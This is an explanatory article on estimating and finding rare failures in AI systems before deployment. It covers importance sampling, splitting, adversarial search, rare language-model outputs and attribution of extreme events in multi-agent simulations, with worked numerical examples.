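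Consulting several mentors helps if their experience differs. If each has run a separate machine fast for 5,000 steps, the chance that none has seen a breakdown is 61% with one mentor, 22% with three and 0.7% with ten. An agent that runs fast only if all ten approve would therefore usually learn of the danger. But if all ten rely on the control program that discards breakdown readings, they will agree that the machine never breaks.

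## Finding and estimating rare failures before deployment

If no mentor has ever seen a failure, a developer can search for one in a simulator before deploying the system. A simulated failure does no real damage, but finding one this rare takes a lot of computing time.

### What plain simulation costs

The plain method, Monte Carlo simulation, runs n independent trials and counts the failures. Each trial scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of n trials has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the random error. Dividing it by p gives

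relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)).

A relative error of 10% requires n = (1 − p)/(0.01p) trials. With p = 0.0001, that is 999,900 trials, or about a million fast steps. About a third of such estimates will still be off by more than 10%. To be within 10% in 95% of cases, the developer needs about 3.8 million fast steps.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should deploy the car only if it fails less than once in 100 million miles, and they conclude that it would have to test-drive the car at least that far. A car that averages one failure per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without failing, so the company would need about 300 million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the car meets the threshold.

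### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the failure common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so:

1. Raise the breakdown probability from 0.0001 to 0.1.
2. Record 0 for each safe step. For each breakdown, record the true probability divided by the simulated one, 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001.
3. Average the records.

The expected average is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, as it should be. The variance per trial is 0.1 × 0.001² − 0.0001², or 0.00000009.

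| | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated breakdown probability | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Record for a breakdown | 1 | 0.001 |
| Variance per trial | 0.0001 | 0.00000009 |
| Trials for a 10% error | 999,900 | 900 |

The example is circular, because the weight of 0.001 contains the very probability that the developer wants to estimate. The method is useful when the developer knows the probability of each small step but not how often the steps combine into a disaster. Suppose the owner goes bankrupt if the machine breaks at least eight times in 10,000 fast steps. On average it breaks once, and the chance of eight or more breakdowns is about one in 98,000. Plain simulation would need about 9.8 million runs of 10,000 steps each for a 10% error. If the developer raises the breakdown probability to 0.0008, a run with k breakdowns has the weight

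(0.0001/0.0008)^k × (0.9999/0.9992)^(10,000 − k),

and about 480 runs are enough.

A poor choice of sampling probability can be worse than leaving the probability unchanged. At 0.01, the machine breaks about 100 times per run, so practically every run ends in bankruptcy but has a weight close to zero. The estimate is still right on average, because the extremely rare runs in which the machine breaks only eight or nine times get enormous weights. A developer who stops before seeing such a run will get an estimate near zero and conclude that bankruptcy is impossible.

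### Splitting and the cross-entropy method

Splitting leaves the simulator's probabilities alone and divides the rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the probability that a score s reaches a target as a product over rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on:

Pr(s ≥ target) = Π Pr(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

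For the bankruptcy, the score can be the number of breakdowns so far. The developer starts many runs, saves those that reach a first breakdown, restarts copies from that moment, records what share reach a second, and so on. The shares for the eight stages are about 63%, 42%, 30%, 24%, 19%, 16%, 14% and 12%, which multiply to about one in 100,000. Reducing the error to 10% takes at least about 24,000 runs, many more than with well-tuned importance sampling but about 400 times fewer than with plain simulation. In the adaptive version, the program sets each level based on the scores from the runs it has just completed.

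The cross-entropy method automatically selects a sampling probability for importance sampling. The program simulates a batch of runs, keeps the worst tenth or so, sets the breakdown probability to the weighted average breakdown rate in those runs, and repeats. In this example, the probability would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.00033, then 0.00062, then 0.00081, which is close to the value that worked well above.

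Splitting and the cross-entropy method both need near misses. A single breakdown has none, because the machine runs normally until it breaks, so splitting has no intermediate level and a cross-entropy batch of 1,000 steps usually contains nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy method for this reason, since their failure signal was a yes or no and one of their trained agents failed only once in 110,000 episodes.

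### Sampling rare events during learning

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, apply importance sampling to learning value functions. They consider events that occur independently of the agent's actions, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Their simulator produces rare events with an adjustable probability ε̂ instead of the true probability ε. After each step, the algorithm multiplies the sum of the observed reward and the discounted value of the next state by ε/ε̂ if a rare event occurred, and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if not. It then updates its value estimate in the usual way.

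The program also learns how often to simulate the event. It keeps running estimates of T, the part of a state's value that comes from rare events, and U, the part that comes from normal steps, and sets

ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|).

The machine's breakdowns depend on its speed, but the method can still evaluate a fixed policy, such as always running fast. With γ = 0.99, T is about −0.99 and U is about 22, so the program would simulate a breakdown on about 4.3% of fast steps instead of 0.01%.

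In tests on small random problems, where the rare event had a probability of 0.001, the standard learning method (temporal-difference learning) did worse than the new method even with 2,300 times as many steps of data. Another test evaluated a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once in 1,460 days. The program raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days, and its estimates settled much sooner than the standard method's.

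The paper gives the network's daily chance of a failure as 0.00896, but nine such links would give only about 0.0062. The program multiplies by this number, so using the wrong figure would inflate the effect of failures by almost half. The figure may only be a misprint, since the paper also reports that the standard method reached the same value in longer runs.

Ciosek and Whiteson later extended the approach from evaluating a policy to improving one. Their method learns which simulated conditions make the policy updates least noisy, and they prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy. *The Surprising Efficiency Of Temporal Difference Learning For Rare Event Prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) shows that a least-squares form of temporal-difference learning can predict rare events far more efficiently than plain simulation. Such methods build the estimate from transitions between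 neighbouring states, so a run that never reaches the disaster can still add information about the path to it.

### Adversarial search with a failure predictor

Adversarial search means looking for the conditions most likely to make a system fail. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions of a run, such as the shape of a racetrack. The final agent failed too rarely to provide training examples, so they used failures by weaker versions of the agent from earlier in training. To find a failure, their program samples many starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

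The program uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. If f(x) is the chance of failure from starting condition x, the most efficient sampler draws x with probability proportional to its natural frequency times √f(x). If two conditions are equally common, one with a 4% risk is therefore drawn twice as often as one with a 1% risk.

They tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing:

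| | Driving, random tests | Driving, predictor | Humanoid, random tests | Humanoid, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median runs to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the number of runs needed to find a failure by a factor of over 3,000, but the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first failure. The search was 61 times faster in computing time, including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor.

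Random testing also made it hard to choose among agents. Of 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, 36 never failed in the random tests, so the tests could not rank them. With the predictor, the experimenters picked an agent more than three times as reliable as one chosen by random testing.

This method depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. A factory could train a predictor on a cheap machine that often breaks on hot days, but if the expensive machine breaks only in the cold, the factory will test it in the wrong conditions. If the predictor underestimates the risk of a dangerous condition, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. The machine in the table always starts from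 the same state, so the method could not improve on random testing there.

### Why a good estimate does not ensure a good decision

A developer who can estimate the risk of any one policy cheaply may still be unable to find the best policy. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, study decisions x that minimise

f(x) + γ p(x),

where f is the ordinary cost, p is the risk of a catastrophe and γ is a weight. For both terms to matter, γ must be roughly one divided by the risk at the best decision, so it is enormous when that risk is tiny.

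One of their examples is equivalent to choosing a cash reserve against a random loss. Let the loss have a standard normal distribution, let each unit of reserve cost 1, and let each unit of uncovered loss cost 100,000. The best reserve is about 4.26, which the loss exceeds once in 100,000 cases. Gradient descent, the usual method in machine learning, repeatedly moves x against the slope of the objective by an amount proportional to the slope. At a reserve of zero the slope is about −50,000, but above the best reserve it is never more than 1. The starting point therefore matters a great deal:

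- From zero with a step size of 0.001, the first step overshoots to 50, and the way back takes about 46,000 steps.
- From zero with a step size of 0.00001, the reserve doesn't overshoot but eventually crawls. At a reserve of 4, each step adds only about 0.00002.
- From 10 with a step size of 0.01, the reserve comes within 0.1 of the best value in about 600 steps.

These figures assume that the program knows every slope exactly, so better estimation would not help with the bad starts.

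Lam and Meesena recommend a "safe start", a decision whose risk is about as low as the optimum's, or lower, even if its ordinary cost is high. For the machine, that would be normal speed. The program can then move step by step to less cautious decisions. It also needs efficient sampling, which it must retune as the decision changes, because the best way to sample failures depends on the current decision.

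They prove that these two ingredients together keep the number of samples from growing exponentially as the catastrophe gets rarer, under assumptions that include convexity and risks that shrink exponentially. They also construct problems in which leaving out either ingredient makes the number grow exponentially. These constructions show that an unsafe start can fail, but not that it always does.

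In a test on a portfolio of ten assets, the method came within 5% of the lowest possible CVaR in all 100 attempts at one of six step sizes and in 98 of 100 at another. It never came that close at any step size with an unsafe start or without importance sampling. The results were less clear-cut for a neural network classifier, where the targets were at least 99% robustness to random noise and more than 80% accuracy. Ordinary gradient descent met both targets only from the safe start, though from the unsafe one it came as close as 98.6% robustness and 79.5% accuracy. Adam, a common method that rescales its steps automatically, met both targets from either start.

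### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can be treated as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small model rated a chosen token as most likely to come next, using random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no cases.

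"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches to estimating how often a model outputs a particular token. Importance-sampling methods search for inputs that favour the target token, then correct for the bias this search introduces. Extrapolation methods don't need to find an input that produces the token. The main one records the model's internal activations on random inputs, splits each recording into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the target token requires two features, one in each part, that each occur in one input in 1,000, the method estimates a probability of one in a million even if no recorded input has both. This estimate is correct only if the features are independent, which is not guaranteed by the parts being uncorrelated.

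Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolation and that both beat plain sampling. They penalized an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities.

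Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They propose a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also propose a new method that applies splitting to the activations, using the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token as the level. On the same benchmark, without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. Extrapolation tended to overestimate, while splitting's estimates were closer on average but more scattered. When the score penalised errors in both directions about equally, splitting was best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When it penalised underestimates heavily, extrapolation did best because of its upward bias.

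The benchmark's reference probabilities are noisy for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so a token with a one-in-a-billion probability appeared only about four times, and its estimate has a relative standard error of roughly 50%.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before millions of people use it. Jones and colleagues (2025), whose work Parulekar and Liu summarise, forecast how the risk of unwanted behaviour grows with the number of queries. They start from the elicitation probability of a query, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour, and extrapolate using extreme value theory, which also underlies the generalised Pareto fits for CVaR.

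As a simplified example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 1,000 test queries and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If the maximum keeps rising tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10 million queries will produce the behaviour once in 100 responses. The forecast fails if the pattern breaks beyond the tested range, or if users send queries unlike those in the test, as people who try to trick a model do.

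Parulekar and Liu also describe two methods from 2026 that deal with complete responses instead of single tokens. Angell and colleagues steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers to one fixed query, then reweight the answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. Dorman and colleagues explore possible responses with a random walk that favours the rare behaviour, which requires generating many full responses.

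### Tracing an extreme event to its causes

When a simulation of many agents produces a disaster, the developer must still find out which actions led to it. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Each action's share is the amount it adds to the risk, averaged over every order in which the actions could be added. For example, if a factory's power fails only when two machines both run fast, running each machine fast gets half of the blame.

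To remove an action, the program replaces it with one that an expert has marked as safe and runs the simulation again. Adding up the scores by time step, agent or type of action shows when the risk arose, who raised it and how. Twenty actions have about a million subsets, so the program samples 1,000 random orders instead of testing every subset. In trials small enough to compute exactly, the sampled scores usually matched the exact ones closely, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

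Tang and colleagues applied this method to groups of 10 or 20 language-model agents in a simulated economy, stock market and social network, with five disasters per setting. In the economy, the risk usually built up long before the event, while in the other two it arose almost at the last moment. To check the scores, they removed the highest-scoring actions and measured how far the risk fell. Their method did best in 24 of 30 comparisons. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, removing three actions cut the risk by 36%, compared with 5% for the best rival method, but with Qwen-Plus it raised the risk by 32%. Some of the published figures also look unreliable, because in the stock market all five methods have exactly the same three-action results for GPT-4o mini as for Claude 3 Haiku, which is probably a copying error.

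They conclude that a few agents typically drive extreme events, because the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, was often above 0.4 for the agents' contributions. But if 20 agents' contributions were random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, their absolute values would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.39. The social network's values, from 0.33 to 0.40, are about that or lower. The evidence of concentration is better for the economy, where the values range from 0.46 to 0.61.

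The analysis also covers only runs that ended in disaster, so it doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is. An action with a high score may be just as common in runs that ended well.

### Failures the simulator leaves out

If the simulator's builder overlooked breakdowns, plain simulation will never produce one, and splitting will have no breakdown to restart from. A developer could force breakdowns with a probability of 0.1, but their probability in the original simulator is zero, so importance sampling would give each one a weight of 0/0.1 and the estimate would still be zero. Frank and colleagues also require the true probability of the rare event as an input, and they expect that learning it from data would be difficult in practice.

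Forcing a breakdown in a simulator can show how much harm the breakdown would cause, provided the simulator also models what happens afterwards.

Tests of language models avoid part of this problem because the developer can run the actual model instead of a simulation, but the developer still has to choose the inputs. For example, an accurate estimate of how a model responds to random hexadecimal strings provides no evidence about a prompt that such strings cannot form.
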